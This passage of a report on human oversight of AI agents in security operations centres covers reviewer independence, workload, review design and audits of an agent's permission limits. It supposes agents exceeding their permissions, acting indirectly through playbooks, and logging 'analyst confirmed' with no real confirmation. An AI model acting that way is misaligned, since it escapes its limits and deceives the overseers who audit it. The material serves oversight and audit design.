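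There is much less evidence about security analysts. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that few studies examine how confidence scores and similar signals affect their decisions. One study, by Kramer and colleagues, involved 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. According to *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), they found that summaries written by a model alone often left out critical details or introduced errors, while analysts who wrote summaries with the model's help could save effort and produce more consistent text. The study concerns the quality of summaries and doesn't establish how often analysts accept a wrong verdict.

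In almost all the interviews for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, practitioners rated over-reliance as the most serious of five risks, above invented details and data leaks. A few admitted that they don't always check a model's output. One SOC manager said that when the tool works well, people skip one review, then another, until the model is making more and more of the decisions without anyone noticing. Practitioners also thought that analysts feel less personally accountable when they share a decision with an AI, which would weaken one of the main reasons for having a person decide. These are opinions about behaviour, and the paper proposes, as future work, an experiment in which senior and junior analysts triage alerts under time pressure with and without AI.

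### Measuring whether the reviewer is independent

A reviewer adds most when she catches the errors the AI actually makes. Ghanem would measure this with the same ratio, $\rho$, that he uses for a second AI model, and he calls it the coincident-failure ratio. For a human reviewer, it compares the share of cases in which an error escapes with the share to expect if she and the AI failed independently:

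$$\rho = \frac{P_{\text{escape}}}{P_{\text{error}} \times P_{\text{miss}}}$$

Here $P_{\text{error}}$ is how often the AI is wrong, and $P_{\text{miss}}$ is how often the reviewer misses errors that somebody else planted among the cases. Suppose the AI errs in 5% of cases and reviewers miss 10% of the planted errors. If the two failed independently, errors would escape in 0.5% of cases. But suppose reviewers miss 40% of the AI's own errors. Then errors escape in 5% × 40% = 2% of cases, and

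$$\rho = \frac{0.02}{0.05 \times 0.10} = 4$$

In a SOC with 600 prepared cases a day, the AI would get 30 wrong. Independent reviewers would miss 3 of those errors, while these reviewers would miss 12. An owner who knew only that reviewers catch 90% of planted errors would underestimate the number of missed errors by a factor of four.

Deference to the AI is one possible cause. Ghanem argues that a person who reads the machine's verdict first is no longer independent of it. He cites a controlled study by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI coding assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure.

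The same ratio can arise without deference if the AI and the reviewers find the same cases hard. Suppose the AI makes all its errors in the hardest tenth of cases, and reviewers miss 40% of errors there but about 7% elsewhere. If the SOC spreads its planted errors evenly over all cases, reviewers miss 10% of them, and the ratio is again 4. Moving the AI's recommendation to a later screen would then change nothing, and reviewers would need better evidence or more time for the hard cases. To distinguish the two causes, a SOC can plant errors in cases as hard as those the AI gets wrong, then compare analysts who see the AI's verdict first with analysts who judge first. Ghanem predicts a higher ratio when the verdict comes first, but he hasn't tested this.

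The ratio is also a poor target on its own. If tired reviewers began to miss 40% of the planted errors as well, the ratio would fall from 4 to 1, which would look perfect, but 12 errors a day would still go uncaught.

### How many cases a person can judge

None of this matters if analysts have no time to review cases. Reviewing 600 prepared cases a day at four minutes each takes 40 hours, which would occupy five analysts for full eight-hour shifts. If meetings, breaks and handovers leave each analyst six hours for review, the SOC needs seven analysts. The table shows what happens with fewer than five, assuming each spends the full eight hours on review.

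| Analysts on review | Time per case if they open all 600 | Cases they finish at four minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 min | 600 |
| 4 | 3 min 12 s | 480 |
| 3 | 2 min 24 s | 360 |
| 2 | 1 min 36 s | 240 |

Two analysts can either spend 96 seconds on each case or leave 360 cases a day unreviewed. Some cases also take much longer than others. An average of four minutes could mean 540 routine cases at three minutes each and 60 serious ones at 13 minutes. If two analysts still give each serious case 13 minutes, they have 20 seconds for each routine one, which is only enough to read a recommendation and click. A real attack that the AI has wrongly labeled harmless is likely to be among those routine cases.

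Rushing through every case can catch more errors than reviewing some properly and leaving the rest unopened. In the earlier example, reviewers catch 60% of the AI's errors. If two of them properly review a random 240 of the 600 cases, they catch about 7 of the 30 errors. Rushing through all 600 at 96 seconds each would catch more, provided they still noticed at least a quarter of the errors. But a rushed case looks finished once it's closed. If cases are left unopened instead, a manager can see the backlog in the queue and ask for staff.

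Most of the practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* wanted language models to lean towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. This is reasonable when a missed attack does far more harm than a wasted review. But the extra false alarms add to the workload of the same analysts, who need to review them carefully, and the interviewees named time pressure and fatigue among the causes of over-reliance.

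A SOC that can't staff the review can hire, or reduce the number of cases by fixing noisy detection rules. It can also raise the ceiling for some harmless, reversible actions, which Ghanem favours when volume would turn approval into rubber-stamping. He predicts that checking a sample of actions within a pre-authorised envelope would catch more errors than approving every action at high volume. This is another hypothesis that hasn't been tested directly, and it fits closing alerts less well than isolating laptops, because a wrong closure is hard to notice afterwards. The owner shouldn't keep the ceiling on paper and count a 20-second review as a decision. Ghanem doesn't consider approval to be oversight if the approver lacks the competence, information or time to review.

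### Designing the review step

Each safeguard uses some of the same scarce time. The table estimates how much each one uses in the SOC with 600 cases. The extra minutes are assumptions, which a SOC should replace with its own measurements.

| Safeguard | Where it applies | Extra time per case | Extra time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement before recommendation | All 600 cases | 1 min | 10 h |
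| Judgement before recommendation | 60 serious cases | 1 min | 1 h |
| Written reason | All 600 cases | 20 s | 3 h 20 min |
| Second reviewer | 5 high-impact containments | 10 min | 50 min |
| Work without AI | 10 cases | 20 min | 3 h 20 min |

The review screen should display the log entry behind each statement in the AI's summary, not just link to it. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but *Trusting the Tool* cites research that found they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. The software should fetch the entries from the log store, because a model can cite a source wrongly. Displaying the entries makes false statements easier to catch, but not omissions. To address omissions, an ordinary playbook can run the same searches on every alert of a given type, regardless of what the AI searches for. In the finance employee's case, the analyst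 would then always see the mailbox rules. These measures require engineering work, give analysts more to read, and widen access to employees' data.

**Judgement before recommendation.** The analyst records "close", "escalate" or "unsure" before seeing the AI's proposal. She should base this on the alert and the playbook's evidence, because the AI's summary already reflects its choices. The safeguard works badly on routine alerts, since nearly all are harmless and an analyst who enters "close" each time without looking will nearly always be right. It makes more sense for serious cases, which take an hour a day instead of ten. Fixed criteria, such as the type of account or the detection rule, should determine which cases count as serious. If the AI selected the cases, attacks it misclassified as harmless would miss the stricter review.

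Analysts should have to give a written reason that names the evidence behind their decision, such as "the address is on the list of company exit points, and the mailbox has no forwarding rule". "Agree with AI" shouldn't be acceptable, and the AI shouldn't draft the text. Many systems require a reason only when someone overrides a recommendation, which makes agreeing easier, so agreement should require a reason too. Buçinca and colleagues didn't test written reasons, so the case for them is weaker than the case for forcing designs. Analysts who must write 600 reasons a day will also start pasting them. Limiting the requirement to escalations, containment and closures of serious cases would keep it meaningful.

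Many SOCs already require two people to approve a new playbook, and they could apply the same rule to high-impact containment, such as isolating a payment server. If two reviewers each missed 40% of the AI's errors independently, both would miss only 16%, but if the second always followed the first, they would still miss 40%. Since automation bias affects teams as well, the second reviewer should see the evidence without the first reviewer's decision, and preferably without the AI's. Waiting for a second review gives an attacker more time, so the first analyst should be free to take a milder step immediately, such as ending the suspicious sessions. The policy should also specify who decides if no second reviewer answers within a few minutes.

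**Cover outside working hours.** If a person must make the decision, someone has to be available at 3 a.m. Filling one analyst's seat around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs before holidays and sickness. An on-call analyst is cheaper, but she has to wake up, log in and understand the case while tired. If she simply approves whatever the AI proposes, her involvement delays the response without adding any judgement. An outside monitoring firm can supply alert people at night, though they may know less about which accounts matter. A small organisation may do better to authorise a few reversible actions for the night hours and have an analyst review them in the morning. Under any of these arrangements, the rota has to include a deputy for each approver and someone who can undo a wrong action.

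### Regular work without the AI

Analysts can't overrule an AI on a task they can no longer do. Ghanem recalls an old observation by Bainbridge, who studied industrial automation, that the more reliable the machine, the less practice people have when they need to take over, and the harder those occasions are. One analyst in the SOC interviews made the same point by asking how many people can still read a paper map.

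Unaided work may also help analysts stay vigilant. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats it as well established that intermittently returning control to the operator can prevent complacency. This is consistent with Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that simple practice doesn't cure it, because spending more hours with an automated system is different from periodically working without one.

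In the SOC with 600 cases, analysts could investigate ten a day from the raw logs. The AI prepares these cases as usual, but the screen hides its work until the analyst has decided. The analyst then compares their work with the AI's to see what evidence each missed. Analysts also practise for an outage at the AI supplier this way. The exercise takes over three hours a day, so it will be the first thing dropped in a busy week unless the owner schedules it and protects the time. Ghanem therefore treats it as a control to plan, like any other.

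### How junior analysts learn

New analysts traditionally learned what normal activity looks like in their company by triaging thousands of dull alerts. That knowledge lets a senior analyst sense when a summary is wrong. If the AI does the triage, juniors start by reviewing conclusions about evidence they have never had to find.

Some people in the industry are optimistic about AI's effect on junior staff. TechRadar's *Trust and judgement*, written by an employee of the security software company Splunk, predicts that junior analysts will encounter higher-level thinking earlier, but concedes that the change may be uncomfortable for teams that learned through repetition. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, the security chief of one large company says that a language-model tool made onboarding much faster. The tool writes its own training material and tests, so nobody can pass by memorising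 old questions. A security engineer at another company liked that juniors now ask a tool their questions, which frees seniors for other work.

Juniors may onboard faster without learning to judge, however. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent work on office tasks in which people given fluent AI assistance had a strong sense of understanding but learned the least. Tariq, Singh and colleagues' study found a lasting benefit for non-experts, which suggests that AI can teach, but a short study can't show what happens to someone who has worked with AI since the first day of her career. Seniors also save time when juniors take their questions to AI, but the juniors then don't hear which questions a senior colleague would ask next.

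Several practitioners said that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, while others said the models help juniors most. Both may be true, and together they are a good reason not to make juniors the main reviewers of AI proposals, though an understaffed SOC is likely to do so.

In a safer sequence, the junior analyst first investigates old cases from raw logs, including some that the AI got wrong. She then works on live cases without AI while a senior checks her decisions. After that she uses the AI's preparation, but records her own verdict first. She may close only the types of alert she can already judge unaided, and she gets authority over containment later. This is slower than giving her a queue of finished summaries in the first week, and it takes time from the seniors who are hardest to spare. A SOC that skips this training saves money for a few years, but when those seniors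 leave, it has to hire from other companies that may have skipped it too.

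## Auditing the limit and deciding when to change it

A limit on the AI can stop holding within a few months, even if the SOC wrote it carefully, configured its tools to match and trained its analysts. An engineer may have added the agent to a group with wider rights, or a busy team may have started accepting every proposal. An audit has to establish whether the AI could have acted beyond the limit, whether it did, and whether people really made the decisions recorded under their names.

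| Question | Test | Evidence to request | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the AI have acted beyond the limit? | Attempt forbidden actions from the agent's account in a test environment, and compare its actual permissions with its row | Permission lists exported by each system's administrator, and the result of every attempt | An attempt succeeds, or the agent has a permission that the row doesn't mention |
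| Did it? | Match every closure and containment action to an earlier decision by a person | The agent's log, the ticket history, and the action logs of the identity and endpoint systems | An action has no matching decision |
| Did people really decide? | Plant seeded cases, and check overrides and review times | Seeded-case results, decision records and screen times | Reviewers miss planted errors, almost never disagree, or decide faster than anyone could read the evidence |

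### A claim that records can settle

The claim that "a person decides every case" is too vague to audit. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that a claim about an agent can be checked only if it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. For example, a SOC could claim that in March, under version 3 of the policy, an analyst recorded a disposition for every foreign sign-in alert before the alert closed. The ticketing system's history would show whether that was true.

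Zhao allows three verdicts on the claim that the limit held. The claim is contradicted if an auditor proves one exception, supported if there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope and that every action complied, and undecidable otherwise. An auditor who finds no violations in incomplete logs therefore can't report that the limit held.

Zhao's worked example describes an invented firm whose agent emails documents. The firm's policy requires a person to approve the recipient and the attachment before anything leaves the firm. For one email, the logs from the agent, the approval server and the mail gateway all agree. For another, the user clicked a confirmation in the agent's chat window, but the approval server has no record of an approval. If that server's log is complete, this email contradicts the firm's claim that it follows the policy. For a later email, the firm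 has lost the server's log for that hour, so nobody can tell whether the email was approved.

A SOC could easily have the same problem as the email with the chat confirmation. An agent's case note saying "analyst confirmed" proves little, because the agent could write it whether or not the analyst had confirmed anything. The auditor needs a decision that the ticketing system recorded from the analyst's user account.

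### What each log entry should contain

The table shows a log entry for the finance employee's alert. The last column matters because an agent's own log can't show that the agent stayed within its limit.

| Field | Example | Which system writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Alert and policy | Alert number, version 3 of the row | Ticketing system |
| What the AI read | Each search, the period it covered, and whether it found records, found nothing or failed | Log store |
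| What the AI proposed | "Escalate", with the full summary, at 9:43 | Agent |
| Versions | Model, prompt, tools and the agent's permissions | The software that runs the agent |
| What the analyst saw | The summary as displayed, the log entries she opened, and when the proposal appeared | Review screen |
| Who decided, when and why | The analyst's name, her first view ("unsure", 9:45), her decision ("escalate", 9:48) and her reason | Ticketing system |
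| What someone executed | Account disabled and sessions ended at 9:49, under the analyst's login | Identity system |

Approve-to-execute needs one more field, which holds the exact action and target that the analyst approved.

UnderDefense's *Human in the Loop SOC Design* (2026), a guide from a company that sells SOC services, limits the approval record to who approved the action, what they saw and why they approved it. What they saw is the easiest of these to lose, so the SOC should save the original summary, because a model asked to write it again may produce a different one. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) adds that auditors need the versions of the policy, the model and the software around it, along with the scope of the agent's credentials and any overrides.

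*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers also log an agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. This could help explain why an agent never searched for forwarding rules. But the model wrote that reasoning itself, so the log store's record of searches is better evidence of what the agent did.

Full logs create a privacy risk because they gather details about employees in one place. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends redacting sensitive fields and limiting access and retention. In the sign-in case, the log entry can point to the mailbox rule without copying any messages.

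An attacker who takes over an agent may also try to erase the evidence. One defence is a hash chain, in which each log entry contains a fingerprint of the entry before it, so later changes are detectable. Someone who controls the whole log could still rebuild the chain, so Zhao wants another party to hold a checkpoint, a copy of the fingerprint at a given moment. An intact chain also can't show that the system recorded every event, because an event that was never logged doesn't break the chain.

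### Testing what the AI could do

Engineers should already have tried the indirect routes, such as playbooks and ticket changes, before they switched the agent on. The audit repeats those attempts with somebody else choosing them, and repeats them after any change to the agent, the playbooks or the ticket rules. Under approve-to-execute, the auditor should also ask the system to disable a test account in each of these situations:

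- nobody has approved the request
- the approval has expired, or the agent has already used it once
- the approval names a different account
- the approval comes from an agent's account
- the approval service is switched off

Every attempt should fail and leave a record. If the test environment has stricter settings than the live one, the results will look too good, so the auditor has to compare the settings in both. Repeating a few attempts in the live system against a decoy account gives more certainty.

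To check permissions, administrators should export the agent's effective permissions from each system, including any inherited from groups, and the auditor should compare them with the row. A permission that the row doesn't mention gives the agent too much power. An entry with no matching permission may mean that the agent isn't doing work the SOC relies on. If the agent has had an extra permission for three weeks, the auditor should search those three weeks of action logs to see whether the agent used it.

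### Finding out what the AI did

The auditor should start from the systems that carry out actions, because an action that the agent failed to log won't appear in the agent's records. For example, she takes every account that the identity system disabled in March and looks for an earlier decision by a person to disable it. Then she checks that each decision was carried out. If an analyst decided to disable an account but the identity system has no record of it, an attacker may still be using the account.

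Under the strict reading, the agent's account should never appear as the account that disabled a user or isolated a machine. The auditor must also check shared accounts. If the SOAR platform disabled a user two seconds after the agent changed a ticket's severity, the agent probably triggered the action. Existing playbooks will explain some of these actions, and the team should be able to explain the rest.

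For dispositions, an auditor can count alerts to find any that are unaccounted for. Suppose detection tools raised 18,000 alerts in a month. Analysts closed 17,100 and escalated 500, and 250 remain open. The AI may have merged the other 150 into other cases, or a product may have resolved them by itself. The count misses alerts that an exclusion prevented, so the auditor also needs the change history of the detection rules.

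### Testing whether people decided

Records can be complete and matching even when analysts approve everything. Ghanem lists seven conditions for effective review, each with an indicator. The last column applies them to a SOC.

| Condition | Indicator | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Share of seeded errors that reviewers catch without AI | Reviewers can't find the attack in raw logs |
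| Time | Median review time against the time available, and queue length | Reviews get shorter as the queue grows |
| Information | Fields missing from decision records | Nobody can tell what the analyst saw |
| Judgement before verdict | Share of decisions with an earlier view on record, and how often that view differs from the AI's | Analysts enter "close" every time |
| Vigilance | Catch rate over time, and override rate against the AI's error rate | The catch rate falls from quarter to quarter |
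| Independence | Reporting lines and a register of conflicts of interest | The team that built the agent also reviews it |
| Ability to halt | Time taken to stop the AI in drills | Nobody on the night shift can stop it |

The override rate, which is how often analysts reject the AI's proposal, means little unless it is compared with the AI's error rate. In the SOC where the AI makes 30 errors a day, perfect reviewers would override it about 30 times a day, and reviewers who miss 40% of the errors would override it about 18 times. If analysts override it only twice a day, they are missing at least 28 errors.

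Ghanem thinks that a person who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing its work. That conclusion is fair only after enough cases. At a 5% error rate, even a perfect reviewer has a 13% chance of finding nothing to override in 40 cases, though the chance falls below 1% in 100 cases.

Overrides can be wrong even when the override rate looks healthy, so the auditor should investigate some of them too. The ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data-protection regulator, recommends logging overrides with what the reviewer considered, and having a way to re-review decisions if a reviewer proves unreliable. The owner shouldn't turn the override rate into a target, because analysts could meet it by rejecting sound proposals.

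A median review time of four minutes may look fine even when a quarter of closures take less than 15 seconds, so the auditor should look at the shortest reviews and check whether the analyst opened any evidence. Forty closures in one minute are a bulk approval, even if the policy calls them something else. A long review time is weaker evidence of careful review, since the analyst may have left the case open while doing something else.

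### Running a programme of seeded cases

A seeded case gives the auditor something that ordinary records lack, a right answer known in advance. The ICO suggests a version of this that it calls "mystery shopping", in which someone supplies deliberately misleading information to check that the reviewer's input is meaningful. A SOC could run its programme as follows:

1. An experienced analyst who isn't on the shift takes an old attack or a red-team exercise, changes the names, addresses and times, and writes down the right answer.
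2. Engineers add the altered records to the logs, tied to decoy accounts and machines, so that searches find them and containment affects nobody.
3. In half the cases, the AI prepares the case as usual. In the other half, someone replaces its proposal with a plausible wrong one.
4. The case enters the normal queue, along with some harmless seeded cases, so that an analyst can't do well by escalating everything.
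5. A coordinator who knows the list tells the analyst as soon as she has decided, before anyone wakes a manager or starts a reporting deadline.

Analysts' decisions on the unaltered proposals show how well the AI and the analyst perform together. Replacing some proposals with erroneous ones also tests whether the analyst would catch an error the AI isn't currently making.

Two seeded attacks a day would take analysts about eight minutes and give 60 results in a month. If analysts miss six of the 60, the measured miss rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 19%. With seven analysts, each would get eight or nine seeded attacks, far too few to rank individuals. Ranking would also encourage analysts to look for signs that a case is fake instead of looking for attacks.

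Ghanem advises rotating test cases and treating them as sensitive, because an attacker who learns them can prepare for them. Vendors shouldn't receive them either, since they could tune their products to pass. Even secret test cases cover only attacks that somebody at the SOC thought of, so a high score is weak evidence of performance against an unfamiliar technique.

### How many closed alerts to sample

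Random samples of closed alerts can reveal mistakes that nobody thought to plant. An auditor picks the alerts by lot, investigates each from the raw logs without seeing the earlier decision, and counts the real attacks. If a share $m$ of all closed alerts were attacks, the chance of finding none in a sample of $n$ would be $(1-m)^n$. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest share that the result leaves plausible:

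$$(1-m)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend that surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication use this rule for samples above 30. The table applies the rule to a SOC, assuming each investigation takes 20 minutes.

| Closed alerts sampled, with no attack found | 95% upper bound on the share that were attacks | Time needed |
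|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10,000 hours |

If one of the 300 sampled alerts is an attack, the bound rises to about 1.6%, and the auditor would need a sample of about 475 to get back below 1%. The rule also assumes that the auditor recognises every attack she investigates. If she recognises only 80% of them, a clean sample of 300 supports a bound of 1.25%.

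Splitting the sample by alert type also weakens it. Three hundred alerts spread evenly over ten types give 30 alerts and a bound of about 10% for each type. A SOC that cares most about sign-in alerts should sample more of those.

If a SOC already has its analysts investigate ten cases a day without AI, it can use those cases for the audit at no extra time. Drawing them at random from closed alerts and hiding the earlier decisions from the analysts gives it a sample of 300 every 30 days.

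But the percentages are shares of closed alerts, not of attacks. Because attacks are rare, most of them can be wrongly closed and still make up a very small share of closed alerts. If the SOC in the earlier example, with 10,000 alerts and 100 attacks, closed every alert as harmless, only 1% of its closed alerts would be attacks, and a random sample of 300 would have a 5% chance of containing none. In the SOC where 0.01% of alerts corresponded to real attacks, a team that closed everything would have about a 74% chance of finding no attacks in a sample of 3,000.

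Seeded cases avoid this problem because every planted attack tests whether the SOC can catch one. If the AI and its reviewers miss none of 300 seeded attacks, the same rule gives an upper bound of 1% on the share of attacks they miss. In the example with 100 attacks, that means at most one missed attack among roughly 9,800 closed alerts, or about 0.01%. Random sampling would require 30,000 investigations to support the same figure.

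This shortcut depends on the seeded attacks being as hard to spot as real ones and on a reasonable estimate of how many attacks occur, and neither is certain. A SOC should therefore spend most of its testing time on seeded attacks but keep checking a smaller random sample, since only the random sample can reveal a kind of attack that nobody planted.

### Expiry and demotion

Some events should prompt a review of the limit, but someone has to notice them. An expiry date triggers a review even if nobody notices one. A SOC can match the date to its annual policy review and choose a shorter period for actions with a large blast radius.

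The row also needs a default that applies if the date passes without a renewal. For containment that the AI performs alone, a sensible default is to require approval for each action until the owner renews the row. That default wouldn't work for log searches, because analysts would have to approve thousands a day. Under a preparation-only ceiling, the agent could instead keep running a fixed list of searches while the screen hides its proposed verdicts. Analysts would still get their evidence, and the restrictions would be inconvenient enough to prompt a renewal.

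Demotion means lowering the AI's level of independence after errors, which is different from undoing an action. Reconnecting a wrongly isolated laptop repairs the damage but leaves the agent free to isolate another one. An AI that only prepares cases can still be demoted. The owner can stop it from giving verdicts but keep its summaries, stop both but keep its searches, or remove it from one type of alert.

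The owner should set the thresholds before any errors occur. For example:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent changes anything outside the case record | Suspend it at once and investigate |
| Someone traces a missed attack to its summary | Hide its verdicts for that alert type until the owner has reviewed the cause |
| Analysts miss more than 15% of seeded attacks in a month | Show the proposal only after the analyst records her own view |
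| Two wrong isolations in a quarter, where the AI may isolate laptops | Reopen the decision |

The last threshold is common but crude, because it ignores the total number of isolations. Two wrong isolations out of four suggest a serious fault, while two out of 400 would be an excellent record for an action that does little harm when wrong. The owner should check the total before reducing the agent's independence. Any analyst on duty should be able to suspend the agent, but only the accountable owner should be able to give it more independence.

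Five measures show whether the owner is keeping the arrangement up to date:

- **Overdue renewals.** If a row has expired and the agent's permissions haven't changed, the expiry date had no effect.
- **Time from a trigger to a changed setting.** This includes the time to reopen the decision and the time to reconfigure the tools. A few days may be acceptable for log searches but not for isolating servers.
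- **Renewals without evidence.** A run of renewals that cite no record suggests that the owner is signing them unread.
- **Mismatches between the row and the actual permissions.** The auditor should record how long each one lasted.
- **Incidents traced to something the row allowed.** After each one, the owner should ask whether the row underestimated the risk, a safeguard failed, or the harm was one that the organisation had knowingly accepted.

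### When the model changes

A model's track record applies only to that model. Ghanem would measure again how far the AI's and the reviewers' errors coincide whenever the organisation changes a model or vendor, or trains a model further. A new prompt, a new tool or a missing log source can change the results just as much, so the organisation should also reconsider the decision after any of these.

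Vallabhaneni and colleagues require every update to their system to pass a test on attack data it wasn't trained on. An update that catches less than a set share of the attacks doesn't go live. Engineers can also run the new version alongside the old one before switching.

The SOC should run the old and new models on the same past attacks and read every case that the old one caught and the new one missed. Requiring a minimum overall share of attacks caught isn't enough, because a new model could catch ten more web scans but miss the only case of stolen administrator rights.

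Many SOCs use a vendor-hosted model, which the vendor may replace without telling them. The contract should require notice. Until it does, the SOC can run the same small set of cases every week and treat a sudden shift in the answers as a change of model.

### Two promotion rules put to the test

Most advice on AI autonomy is that an AI should earn it. Mitiga's *Autonomy Is Earned, Not Installed* (2026), written by a security practitioner for a company that sells security software, compares an agent to an employee on probation, who gets more authority for each kind of decision as evidence accumulates. How well this works depends on how much evidence is required before authority is increased.

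Suppose an owner promises that the AI may isolate laptops on its own after 40 isolations in a quarter with no errors. That record would leave a 95% upper bound of about 7% on the AI's error rate, and a single error among the 40 would raise the bound to about 11%. The rule could also pass a less accurate AI and fail a more accurate one. An AI that is wrong 5% of the time has a 13% chance of passing, while one that is wrong 2% of the time is more likely to fail than pass.

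Under the invented costs used earlier, a 7% error rate would be far lower than ordinary laptops require. An owner who wants errors below 2% would need to see 150 correct isolations in a row, which would take nearly a year at 40 a quarter. A 1% limit would take nearly two years. The vendor will probably have replaced the model by then, so replaying old cases through the new model is the only practical way to build a record that large.

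The cases the rule leaves out are a more serious problem than its small sample. If analysts approved 40 of the AI's 60 proposals and rightly rejected the other 20, all 40 isolations were correct, but a third of the proposals were wrong. The record has to count every proposal because nobody will reject the bad ones after the promotion. Forty correct isolations also provide no evidence about attacks for which the AI proposed no isolation, about servers, or about an attacker who plants a cover story.

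The other rule, from UnderDefense's *The Complete AI SOC Implementation Guide* (2026), would let the AI act alone on a class of alerts once it has agreed with human decisions more than 90% of the time for 30 to 60 days. An AI that called every alert harmless would pass, because attacks are so rare. The other UnderDefense guide says that agents should advance only on "measured false-positive performance". The same AI would have a perfect score on that measure, because it would never raise a false alarm.

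In *Agentic SOC in 2026*, Prasetya applies the 90% rule separately to each alert type, because an agent that reaches 98% on impossible travel might manage only 60% on data leaks. This is an improvement, but attacks are rare within each type too, so an agent could still pass while missing them. He also recommends a better test, replaying old tickets with known verdicts to measure what share of the real attacks the agent would have closed.

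Old tickets contain the analysts' mistakes, and real attacks of one type may be scarce. To support a claim that the miss rate is below 5%, the SOC needs 60 attacks with none missed, which would take 15 years at four confirmed attacks a year. The SOC can use seeded attacks to reach that number sooner.

Measuring agreement between the AI and analysts is still somewhat useful during a trial, mainly because it identifies the cases where they disagree. With 600 cases a day, a rule requiring 90% agreement allows up to 60 disagreements a day. If an independent analyst settles a sample of them, the SOC learns how often the AI was right and the person was wrong, which the agreement rate doesn't show.

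A sounder promotion rule names the action and sets its conditions before the trial begins. To let the AI disable ordinary employees' accounts at night, an owner might require all of the following:

- a record of every proposal to disable an account, including the rejected ones, with a wrong share below a stated maximum
- at least 60 seeded attacks, some with cover stories, and a stated maximum number of misses
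- measured waiting times showing that people answer too slowly at night
- a tested way to restore accounts, and a named person whom the system alerts
- limits on which accounts the AI may disable, how many and for how long, with an expiry date

Mitiga would limit an agent to recommendations if the team can't say how fast it could reverse a mistake and who would be called. A good record alone isn't a reason to let the agent contain threats without approval, so the time spent waiting for approval matters too. If analysts already approve containment within two minutes at all hours, the organisation gains little by removing that step. In a SOC that limits AI to preparation, removing it also changes that limit, so the accountable owner has to approve the change, not the SOC manager.

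### Who should audit, and what an outsider can verify

The people who build or run the agent shouldn't audit it, and neither should its vendor or a SOC manager whose budget depends on the agent's success. The vendor can, however, explain the logs. In a large organisation, internal audit can compare permissions and match records, a red team can attempt the forbidden actions, and experienced analysts from another team can investigate the sampled alerts. A small company may need an outside firm to attempt the forbidden actions and investigate the alerts.

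An AI could help match thousands of records, but it shouldn't judge the sampled alerts on its own, since it may make the same mistakes as the AI under audit.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* objects to using the word "verified" without explanation. A report should state who checked, what evidence they used, how independent they were of the system's operators, and when they stopped checking. If full independence isn't possible, the report should name the assumptions the auditor and the operators share.

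Customers, insurers and regulators may want assurance from someone who isn't allowed to read the cases. An outsider can check a good deal without them:

| Subject | What an outsider can do without reading cases | What remains unverified |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Watch administrators export them, and choose forbidden actions to attempt on decoy accounts | Routes that nobody tried |
| Past actions | Match actions to decisions using times and case numbers, with codes in place of names | Actions that bypassed every log |
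| Unaltered logs | Hold a nightly checkpoint and compare it later | Events that no system recorded |
| Human review | Supply seeded cases built from invented data, and see the results | What analysts understood in real cases |
| Closed alerts | Draw the case numbers at random and watch the count | Whether the internal investigator judged each case correctly |

The codes have to be the same in every system, or the outsider can't tell that the account in an analyst's decision is the one the identity system disabled. The outsider should also draw the random case numbers after receiving that night's checkpoint, so nobody at the SOC can alter the records of the chosen cases without leaving a trace.
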